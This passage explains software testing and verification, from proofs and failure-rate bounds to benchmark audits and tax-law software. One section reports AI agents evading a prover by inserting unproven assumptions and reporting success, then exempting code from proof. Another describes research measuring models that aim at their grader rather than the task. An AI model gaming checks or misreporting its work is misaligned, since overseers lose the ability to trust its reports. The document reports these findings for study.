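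Howden's result does not rule out procedures for restricted classes of programs. Chow cited it but still claimed a valid and reliable strategy, because he considered only finite-state machines with a limited number of states. Mutation testing also relies on a restriction, though a vaguer one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, looked for finite test data that would prove a program correct as long as it was "not pathological". A tester who can't justify any such restriction has to rely on statistics, which can estimate how often the program fails but can't prove that it never does.

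### Proof compared with testing

A proof of correctness reasons from the program's text and covers every input at once. For the library's program, it needs only three cases:

1. If the reader is under 18, the program returns $0, which is the right fine.
2. If the reader is 18 or over and 20 cents a day comes to more than $10, the program replaces the amount with $10, which is right.
3. If the reader is 18 or over and the amount is $10 or less, the program returns it unchanged, which is also right.

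This covers delays of any length, while the exhaustive test stopped at 365 days. But most programs are far harder to reason about. Dijkstra wrote a long proof that a simple loop works and admitted that its "pomp and length" infuriated him.

Many testers reply to Dijkstra that no method gives complete certainty, including proof, because people make mistakes in proofs and the software that checks them can have faults. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that random testing of Frama-C, a tool for analyzing programs, led its developers to fix fifty bugs. The testers are right, but proof and testing are still not equivalent. Someone can find and correct a mistake in a proof, but a sample of tests leaves other inputs unexamined even if everyone has done their work perfectly.

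The newsletter essay makes a better practical case for testing. A few tests may find a real bug, while a partly finished proof often yields little. Provers also raise false alarms. In the essay's example, a function finds the item before a given one in a list, and the prover warns that the list might be empty at a point where it cannot be. The programmer must then add hints until the prover accepts the code. Donaldson worked mainly on proof methods for 12 years, then switched to fuzzing because it worked on programs with millions of lines and found bugs that their developers wanted to fix.

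A more basic objection is that a proof shows that a program agrees with a specification, but the specification may not describe what people want. If the library's specification exempts readers aged "18 or under" by mistake, the program with the slip has a valid proof. The specification in the essay's list example turned out to be wrong, and the author noticed only while checking the piece.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the computer. Dijkstra acknowledged that a proof that assumes perfect arithmetic may not hold on a real machine, and advised programmers to state the properties they rely on. He had learned this when he and his colleagues made a programming language treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. Under that rule, a = b and b = c no longer implied a = c, and they soon reversed the decision.

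### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main reason few programmers proved their software correct was the work it took. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Updating the proofs for one new feature took about a person-year. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979, arguing that a modified program might be no easier to verify than the original.

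Language models have changed this quickly. Donaldson describes a step change in the ability of the leading models of late 2025 to write formal proofs. Formal proof suits them because a separate, non-AI program checks each step. As long as that checker works properly, even many bad attempts waste only time and money.

In one of the largest trials so far, Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software at the German company secunet. The software came to about 78,000 lines of code, and the prover established 49,280 conditions. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs for the agents' modules. For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the agents needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had taken about six weeks on a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates that supervision took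 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand, but this rests on that single comparison. For most modules, the agents proved only that the program would not hit errors such as numbers too large to store, not that it computed the right results.

Other results from 2026 support this. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than systems built for writing proofs. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that the leading agent on VeriSoftBench, a set of proof tasks from verification projects, solved 94% of them, but calls the cost of running such agents prohibitive. By October, the system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) solved up to 100% of the tasks on two of five benchmarks. It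 cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor.

Donaldson also cites growing evidence that models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes. If this becomes practical enough, a team could prove its program correct again after each change, as well as rerun its tests. The proof would then support the untested-case claim, but only for behavior the specification covers correctly.

Philipp's agents made mistakes that no proof caught. In a program for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, an agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The prover accepted the program because nobody had specified the right order. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In the FrodoKEM scheme, the agent wrote a routine that was right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones.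 The routine passed the proofs and the standard test cases for the smallest version, and only the standard test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

The agents also evaded the prover. When one couldn't prove some of the required conditions, it inserted an instruction for the prover to assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agents began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. Some exemptions are legitimate, so he couldn't ban them all, and so a person has to review them.

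## Estimating the failure rate from passed tests, and why a reused suite says less

A tester who cannot prove a program correct can still estimate how often it will fail. If the program passes enough randomly chosen cases, the tester can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. However, most regression suites do not meet the conditions for that calculation.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. The program gets each one right with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests 37% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same program would pass 299 tests just under 5% of the time. After 299 passes, either the failure rate is below 1% or the tester has seen a result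 that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit here. For n passed tests, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
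| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so the same 299 tests are enough for the library's program, with its 44,286 combinations, and for a program with far too many inputs to try.

But a low failure rate is a weaker result than correctness. If all 44,286 combinations were equally likely, the slip about 18-year-olds would make the program fail on 0.82% of inputs. A tester who drew 299 of them at random would miss it about 8% of the time, and would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, even though every 18-year-old with a late book still paid nothing.

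The 95% is also not the probability that the program fails on less than 1% of inputs. Suppose every program a tester receives fails on 1.1% of inputs. About one in 27 of them will pass 299 tests, and the 1% limit will be wrong for every program that passes.

A tester willing to accept one failure needs 473 tests to support the same 1% limit. Nearly all AI systems fail sometimes. For these systems, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes calculating an upper limit on the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure not yet seen. The tester can recalculate this limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. This method also requires randomly drawn inputs.

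### The conditions behind the limit

The 3/n limit holds if the tester draws cases at random from the operational profile, the oracle is right, the runs are independent, and the system stays the same.

The operational profile is the distribution of inputs the system will meet in real use. A program has a failure rate only relative to a profile. At a library next to a high school, 18-year-olds might return a tenth of all late books, and the faulty program would get a tenth of the fines wrong. At a children's library, it might never make a mistake.

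*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how far two competent testers can disagree because of this. An AI system recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for each animal by its real share.

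People who build regression suites rarely draw cases at random. They choose boundary values, old bugs and strange inputs because these are more likely to reveal faults. It would make no sense to divide 3 by the 248 million tests that SQLite's developers run before a release, because those tests are not a random sample of users' queries.

The calculation counts only the failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle misses half of all failures, n passes limit the rate of detected failures to 3/n and the true failure rate to about 6/n.

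Tests are not independent when they repeat one another. Running 300 cases a hundred times each produces 30,000 passes, but if the program always gives the same output for the same input, they provide no more evidence than 300 passes. The same is partly true of cases that differ only slightly.

The last condition is a particular problem for regression testing, which people do because the system has changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. They conclude that high confidence in a fix seems to require running the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure from it. Evidence from the old version can carry over if someone shows that a change affects only certain inputs, as safe test selection does. Otherwise the tester must restart the count with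 each version.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Many projects can reach a limit of 0.01%, but some systems need to be far safer. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

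Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long the necessary tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

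Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, because few inputs arrive during its ten-hour mission. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, so its testing time is back to over a million years. The tester also has to check each answer, which can take much longer than producing it.

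Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and project the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program to the required reliability. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

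Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In the tests of one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

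They also derived a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of surviving another thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that the basic message of their 1993 paper still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle were fully trustworthy. The 1993 paper describes the more practical response of designing the surrounding system to rely less on the software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume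 that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and engineers add separate safety mechanisms to provide any further reliability needed. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 failure-free tests would support a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000.

### Adding what the tester already knew

The 3/n limit uses only the test results. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which is how likely the tester thought each possible failure rate was before the tests, and updates it with the results. If the tester had good reasons to trust the system beforehand, fewer tests may be enough.

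Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. An earlier RAND Corporation study had used the classical method and found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. (Dividing 3 by 275 million gives the same rate.)

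Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a goal and for a degree of confidence, before any road tests, that the car has met it. Suppose the goal is a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident. Their method then makes the most pessimistic assumption this allows, which is that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver. Such a car is the hardest bad car to detect. The calculation goes as follows:

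1. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and the assessor wants 95%, or 19 to 1. The tests have to multiply the odds by 19/9, about 2.1.
2. A good car is more likely than a bad one to drive n miles without a fatal accident. The ratio of the two probabilities is about e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two fatality rates, here about 1.08 per 100 million miles.
3. Setting e^(dn) equal to 2.1 gives n ≈ 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

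If the assessor were only 50% confident, the same calculation would give about 273 million miles, close to RAND's result. With 10% confidence, it would give about 477 million. Prior evidence therefore reduces the testing needed only if it is favorable and the assessor can justify it.

The 90% might come from simulations, from checks of a separate safety system that stops the car, or from the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that people can often justify such strong beliefs about software. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has even odds of lasting a million hours. The assessor must have believed before the test that the odds were almost even (46% in the most favorable case they tried), so the test adds very little.

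Even a prior that looks neutral can greatly affect how many tests are needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, started with a prior that treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That prior requires 4,602 failure-free tests for 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then kept only the total probability that the prior gives to each of three broad ranges and assumed the worst about how it was spread within each range, which raised the number of tests to about 47,000. To justify the smaller number, an assessor would need evidence for the finer details of the prior. They also cite research showing that small departures from independence between tests can change the conclusions considerably. Bayesian methods can use extra evidence well, but they still depend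 on representative cases and a correct oracle.

### Ariane 5

A good record in one operational profile may be no evidence of reliability in another. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

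The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so the two rockets would share software.

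During those 40 seconds, the function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The error shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the active one, which ran identical software. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

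The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the unit with that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered the unit already qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. Investigators later ran such a simulation and reproduced the failure.

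More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because on that rocket's trajectory the number could not reach the limit. Any failure rate estimated from those flights would have been right for Ariane 4, but the same software would have failed on every flight that followed Ariane 5's trajectory.

### What happens when developers reuse the cases

Even a random sample from the right profile loses some of its value when developers see the results and respond to them. Suppose the library draws 299 cases at random and shows its programmer every failure. The faulty program fails one case, an 18-year-old who is ten days late. The programmer could add a line that returns $2 for only that age and delay. The program would then pass all 299 tests but still be wrong for the other 364 delays. Few programmers would do this deliberately, but anyone who keeps adjusting a program until the failures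 disappear may fix the tested cases more thoroughly than the rest.

Choosing among versions has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at individual cases. A version that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests. If a team tries 20 such versions with unrelated faults and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team may then claim 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1%, although every version fails on 1% of inputs.

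The effect is larger for scores than for perfect passes. If 1,000 programs guess the answers to the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the best one will typically get about 66 right, but on new questions it will get about half right.

The obvious remedy is to draw new cases each time, but this is expensive when a person has to work out every right answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found a way to use one hidden set many times. Researchers in machine learning usually divide their data into a training set, which they can study freely, and a holdout set, which they keep for checking the result. Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout set:

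1. The developer asks a question whose answer is an average, such as what share of cases a new version gets right.
2. The algorithm works out the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers are close, it gives the developer the answer from the training set, which the developer could have found alone.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the new version probably fits the training set better than it fits new cases. The algorithm then gives the answer from the holdout set, with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
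5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also varies the threshold slightly at random, so no single hidden case has much influence on what the developer sees. The developer therefore cannot learn enough about individual cases to fit a program to them. The proof uses differential privacy, a technique originally designed to protect people's records in databases.

A question uses one unit of the budget only when the two sets disagree, which indicates overfitting, so a careful developer can ask a great many questions. A larger budget requires a larger holdout set or less accurate answers. The guarantee also assumes that the hidden cases were a random sample, and Thresholdout cannot correct a wrong oracle.

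A regression suite shows the programmer which case failed, what the program returned and what it should have returned, because the programmer needs this information to fix the fault. A team that also wants to estimate the failure rate should therefore keep a second set of cases hidden from developers. Once the team shows a developer a case from that set, it can move the case to the regression suite and draw a replacement.

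### Audits of AI-written code

AI coding agents have given researchers an unusually good chance to check how much a passed test shows. Developers have often compared agents using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent receives a project's code from before a fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the real fix and should now pass, as well as a small regression suite of tests that passed before and should still pass.

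*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed these tests. Running all of each project's own tests, instead of only the ones the benchmark uses, showed that 68 were wrong. The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which the agent's patch and the human developer's patch behave differently. It found differences in 260 patches, and the full set of project tests had caught only 45 of those.

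The agent's patch can differ from the human patch and still be correct, because the human patch may include incidental behavior that nobody required. The researchers checked a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a later audit that reviews these results, they judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches had passed every test the projects' developers had written. If the sample is typical, about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, and the systems' scores were 6.4 percentage points too high on average. That estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, so the true share could be considerably higher.

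*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the tests that let such patches through. Some never run the part of the program that the patch affects, and others run it but accept an answer that is only superficially right. Its method for addressing the second weakness resembles mutation testing. It creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them.

Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, are stricter than the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR, which evaluates AI systems, allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The share that were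 wrong may be smaller, since maintainers also reject working code that is hard to read or maintain. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better, and they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

The tests also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, which models solved more often. But even if none of those had flawed tests, at least 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

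OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark for flaws too. Much of the rise surely reflects better models, but the pass rate alone cannot show how much, because developers also use the scores to guide their work, and the tasks come from existing projects whose code may have been in the models' training data.

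### Models that aim at the grader

Graders have a more direct influence when they are part of training. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model to produce more of the outputs that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a test suite or another model. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it can instead learn to predict what the grader will reward and produce that. Both usually lead to the same output, so developers cannot tell from a high score which one the model learned.

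Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained it on artificial documents that might say, for example, that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop while the users prefer another. If the model then writes loops the grader's way, it is probably aiming at the grader. Teaching it only about the grader would not be enough, because the model might assume that users wanted the same thing. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

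If a model has learned to satisfy its grader, passing more tests of the same kind is poor evidence that it does the task well. The tester needs cases where satisfying the grader and doing the task require different outputs, and an oracle that was not used in training.

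## Testing software that applies written law

The library's rule about fines is a small written law, and governments use much larger programs to apply the laws that set taxes, benefits and public salaries. Errors in these programs can be very expensive. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, give the example of Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which was supposed to save $70 million a year. More than half of the country's civil servants had problems with their pay, and the government had to spend an unplanned $2.2 billion.

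Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, argues that the best laws to turn into programs use rules rather than standards, belong to fields where people value clarity, and have recurring patterns. Tax law has many rules, such as "income over $56,844", that a program can apply directly, while a standard such as "reasonable care" requires judgment.

### A new compiler for the French income tax

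The French tax code is about 3,500 pages long. The program that calculates income tax has about 90,000 lines in M, a language the tax authority designed in 1990, and a compiler translates them into C. M could not express calculations involving several years' returns, so in 1995 the authority began writing those directly in C. That code grew to 35,000 lines, which the authority kept secret for fear of security problems. Programmers update both parts every year as the law changes.

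Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, describe a new compiler, Mlang, and a small language, M++, to replace the secret C code. They left the tax rules in M unchanged, so the new system had to calculate the same tax as the old one for every household.

They needed over a year to find out exactly what the old system did. At first they could only type invented households into the authority's online tax simulator and compare the results. Later the authority let them read the old compiler's code in its offices, as long as they took nothing away. They had to copy some odd behavior, such as treating a blank box on the tax form differently from a zero. The old system also rounds a positive number by adding 0.50005, instead of 0.5, and dropping the decimals, so 2.49996 becomes 3. A compiler with ordinary rounding would return 2 and fail the comparison,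 whichever answer the law requires.

### Three sets of test cases

Lawyers write the tax authority's test cases by hand every year. Merigoux and colleagues extracted 476 usable cases, meaning ones that do not make the program report an error, and Mlang gave the expected result for all of them. Many of the lawyers' cases came from earlier editions of the tax code and described situations that the current edition would reject, so Leung and White would call them obsolete. The suite also covered a limited variety of households, because the authority had no tool for generating new ones.

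The researchers first altered the lawyers' cases at random and discarded any that caused an error, which left 1,267 valid cases. Mlang passed them all. These cases helped the researchers work out how M behaves, but they covered few new situations because they were so close to the originals.

Random changes rarely produce a tax return that is both valid and unusual, because the boxes on the form restrict one another. For example, a taxpayer cannot be both single and married. The researchers therefore used American Fuzzy Lop, the fuzzer that had found faults in SQLite. It searches for inputs that crash a program, so they made the program "crash" whenever a return was valid. In a few hours it found about 30,000 valid returns, which a companion tool reduced to 275. These exercised rules that the lawyers' cases never had, and the fuzzed cases also exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

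Ordinary coverage was little help in comparing these suites because the compiled tax program has few branches. Most of its lines calculate one amount from others and run for any household. Merigoux and colleagues instead counted how many different values each line calculated during the tests, which they called value coverage. In the library's program, the line `amount = 0.20 * days` produces only $1.00 if every book in the suite is five days late. A book ten days late adds a second value, $2.00.

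By this measure, the randomly altered cases, though more than twice as numerous, covered fewer lines than the lawyers' cases. The fuzzed cases covered more lines than either other set, and many more lines took two or more values.

Like ordinary coverage, value coverage does not show that the values are right, and it does not require tests at the limits of a rule.

### What 100% agreement certified

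Mlang's results support the no-change claim because the new system calculated the same tax as the old one on the stored cases. The cases written by lawyers also give some support to the tested-case claim.

No lawyer worked out the right tax for the generated cases. MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, the project's own description, warns that passing the randomized tests shows only that Mlang reproduces the authority's calculation. It does not show that the calculation follows the law. If a programmer misread an article years ago and wrote the mistake into M, Mlang would reproduce it and the generated cases would still pass.

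The authority also had not given the researchers its tests for the special rules that apply when it adjusts someone's tax after an audit. Because the 476 cases leave out any that cause an error, they do not test whether the old and new systems reject the same invalid returns.

Merigoux and colleagues expected all French returns to go through the new compiler, Mlang, within a few years. By September 2022, according to MLanguage, Mlang passed all of the tax authority's private tests for income earned from 2018 to 2021. The developers' public repository closed to further changes on January 30, 2026. The *Mlang* entry in code.gouv.fr's catalogue of French public-sector software lists another repository, created in early 2026, under the tax authority's own account. This looks like a handover to the authority, but it does not establish that Mlang now calculates people's actual tax.

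### Sixteen relations for American tax software

In the United States, many people prepare their own tax returns with commercial or free software, and they are responsible for its mistakes. In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the US Tax Court held that misusing tax software, even accidentally, is no defense against penalties for an inaccurate return. Testers of this software have no public test cases like the French lawyers' cases.

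*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) instead uses metamorphic relations, which compare the results for similar taxpayers. The researchers worked with tax experts to derive 16 relations from the tax service's publications. Under one relation, a blind taxpayer must not get a worse result than an otherwise identical taxpayer who is not blind. The researchers built a tool, TenForty, to check the relations on OpenTaxSolver, a free program with a new version for each tax year.

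Four of the relations concern the earned income tax credit, which reduces the tax of workers with low and moderate incomes. Two of those four deal with taxpayers who are not eligible for it. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not claim it if their income was above $56,844, and married people filing separately could not claim it at all. Entering a credit should therefore have made no difference to these taxpayers' refunds. TenForty checks this as follows:

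1. Invent a taxpayer who is not eligible, and enter a credit anyway.
2. Make a copy of the taxpayer with the credit set to zero.
3. Run OpenTaxSolver on both, and record a failure if the refunds differ by more than $1.
4. Repeat with variations, concentrating on the taxpayers who produced the largest differences.

The researchers ran each search for 15 minutes and averaged the results of ten runs:

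| Tax year | Income limit for joint filers | Failed tests, joint filers above the limit | Failed tests, separate filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $54,884 | 0 of 37,035 | 0 of 37,634 |
| 2019 | $55,952 | 0 of 37,170 | 0 of 36,660 |
| 2020 | $56,844 | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,381 of 19,936 |
| 2021 | $57,414 | 16,556 of 16,556 | 0 of 32,343 (new rule) |

The 2020 results are regressions, because the 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver refused the credit to both groups and the 2020 version allowed it. In all, seven of the 16 relations failed in the 2020 version, while none had failed in the earlier two.

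The 2020 version probably did not check income at all, as Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest at one point in the paper. They also suggest that nobody had updated the income limit for joint filers, but that would not explain why every test failed. A program that still used the 2019 limit of $55,952 would also refuse the credit to everyone above $56,844, so the relation would hold.

An outdated limit would cause the opposite mistake, such as refusing the credit to an eligible couple with an income of $56,500. The four relations about this credit would not detect that mistake, because they require only that an eligible couple's refund be no smaller with the credit than without it. A stored case with the right refund for such a couple would detect it.

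A new feature may have caused another regression. Taxpayers can deduct medical expenses only above 7.5% of their income, so smaller expenses should not affect the refund. In the 2020 version, 15 of 36,160 tests of this relation failed. TenForty found that the taxpayers in the failing cases had itemized their deductions and had medical expenses above $13,487. The 2020 version was the first to let taxpayers itemize, and the researchers suspect that the programmers did not handle every case when they added the option. In the 2021 version, 5,508 of 27,348 tests failed.

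### When the law changes the right answer

For the 2021 tax year, married people filing separately became eligible for the earned income credit. The researchers' relation for this group had required the same refund with and without the credit, so they had to replace it. The new relation required the refund with the credit to be at least as large as the refund without it.

The 2021 version of OpenTaxSolver passed every test of the new relation, although Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that nobody had fixed the fault. The program still counted the credit for these taxpayers, which was wrong in 2020 but allowed in 2021. A tester who kept the 2020 relation would have reported thousands of false alarms. The new relation is also weaker, since a program that ignored the credit would satisfy it.

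Metamorphic relations may need less upkeep than stored refunds. Ten of the 16 needed no change between 2020 and 2021, and most of the others needed only a new dollar limit. But somebody still has to notice that the law has changed and work out which relations the change affects.

### Linking each rule to its article

To find the cases that a new law affects, a tester needs to know which provision each part of the program applies. The old French tax software, written in M, makes this very difficult. *Catala* (2022), a paper in the bulletin of the French computing society, shows an expression from it that only its writer could match to an article of law. Grimmelmann credits M++ with trying to follow the tax code section by section, but M++ mainly runs the old M rules several times with different settings, so it does not show which provision each rule applies.

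The article introduces Catala, a programming language designed to keep these links. The language's entry in OCaml's software index, *package catala*, describes the method as annotating each line of a legal text with its meaning in code. Lawyers and programmers can then read each article of the law and its translation together.

Catala also follows the way that tax and benefit laws often state a general rule in one article and exceptions in others. Goutagny and colleagues give a simplified example of an income tax:

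- The tax is 20% of income.
- If income is $10,000 or less, the rate is 10%.
- If the household has three or more children, the rate is 15%.

This law does not state which rate applies to a poor family with three children. With an income of $8,000, the family would owe $800 under one exception and $1,200 under the other. Catala reports this conflict, whereas an ordinary program would apply whichever exception the programmer happened to put first, and people might not notice that the programmer had decided a legal question.

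### 186,390 cases for French housing benefits

Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to find such conflicts and to generate test cases for laws written in Catala. It works in three steps:

1. Run the program on any input and record the conditions that determined the result, such as "income is $10,000 or less" and "fewer than three children".
2. Reverse one of the conditions, and use a program called a solver to find an input that fits the new combination.
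3. Run the program on that input, and repeat until no new combination is possible.

For the simplified tax, it generates four cases:

| Income | Children | Rate that applies | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10% | $0.00 |
| $0 | 3 | 10% or 15% | Conflict |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20% | $2,000.00 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15% | $1,500.00 |

The four cases cover every path through the program, but the first is a poor test of the 10% rate. A household with no income owes nothing whatever the rate is, so a lawyer would approve the result even if the programmer had typed 12%.

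The largest law the researchers tried was the French housing benefit for renters, part of a program of 19,655 lines including the legal text. CUTECat generated 186,390 cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict, in the rules for people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the relevant public administrations to resolve it. They considered the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation, so there is no correct answer to store for this case.

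CUTECat can automatically detect a conflict, a missing rule or a calculation error such as division by zero. For every other case, it produces an amount, and a lawyer has to judge whether that amount is lawful. At five minutes each, checking all 186,390 cases would take one lawyer more than 15,000 hours.

Lawyers prefer round numbers when they check a calculation by hand, so the researchers made CUTECat try incomes such as $11,000 before incomes such as $10,000.01. For a smaller version of the housing benefit program, 87% of the 17,435 generated cases used only multiples of 100 for amounts of money. Lawyers can also remove impossible cases. Some of the generated households lived overseas in housing zone 3, although the researchers believed that all French overseas territories were in zone 2.

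Even before a lawyer has seen the generated cases, testers can run two versions of the program on them and compare the results. While evaluating CUTECat, the researchers found that Catala programs translated into Python sometimes rounded numbers differently from Catala's own interpreter, and they reported and fixed the fault.

They also planted 20 faults in the housing benefit program, and CUTECat found all of them in 0.55 seconds on average. The planted faults all involved missing or conflicting rules, which CUTECat can recognize on its own, so the result doesn't show that it can find other kinds. If a programmer typed 16% instead of 15%, that would create no conflict or gap, and only a person or another oracle could find the mistake.

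Ordinary code coverage was unreliable here too. On a small program translated into Python, a single run executed 65% of the lines, while tests that took every possible path through it executed barely 80%. Someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that a fifth of the law was untested. The researchers suspect the translation adds a lot of unnecessary code. CUTECat only partly supports dates and lists, so it can miss cases in laws that depend on them.

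### Updating expected outputs after a change of law

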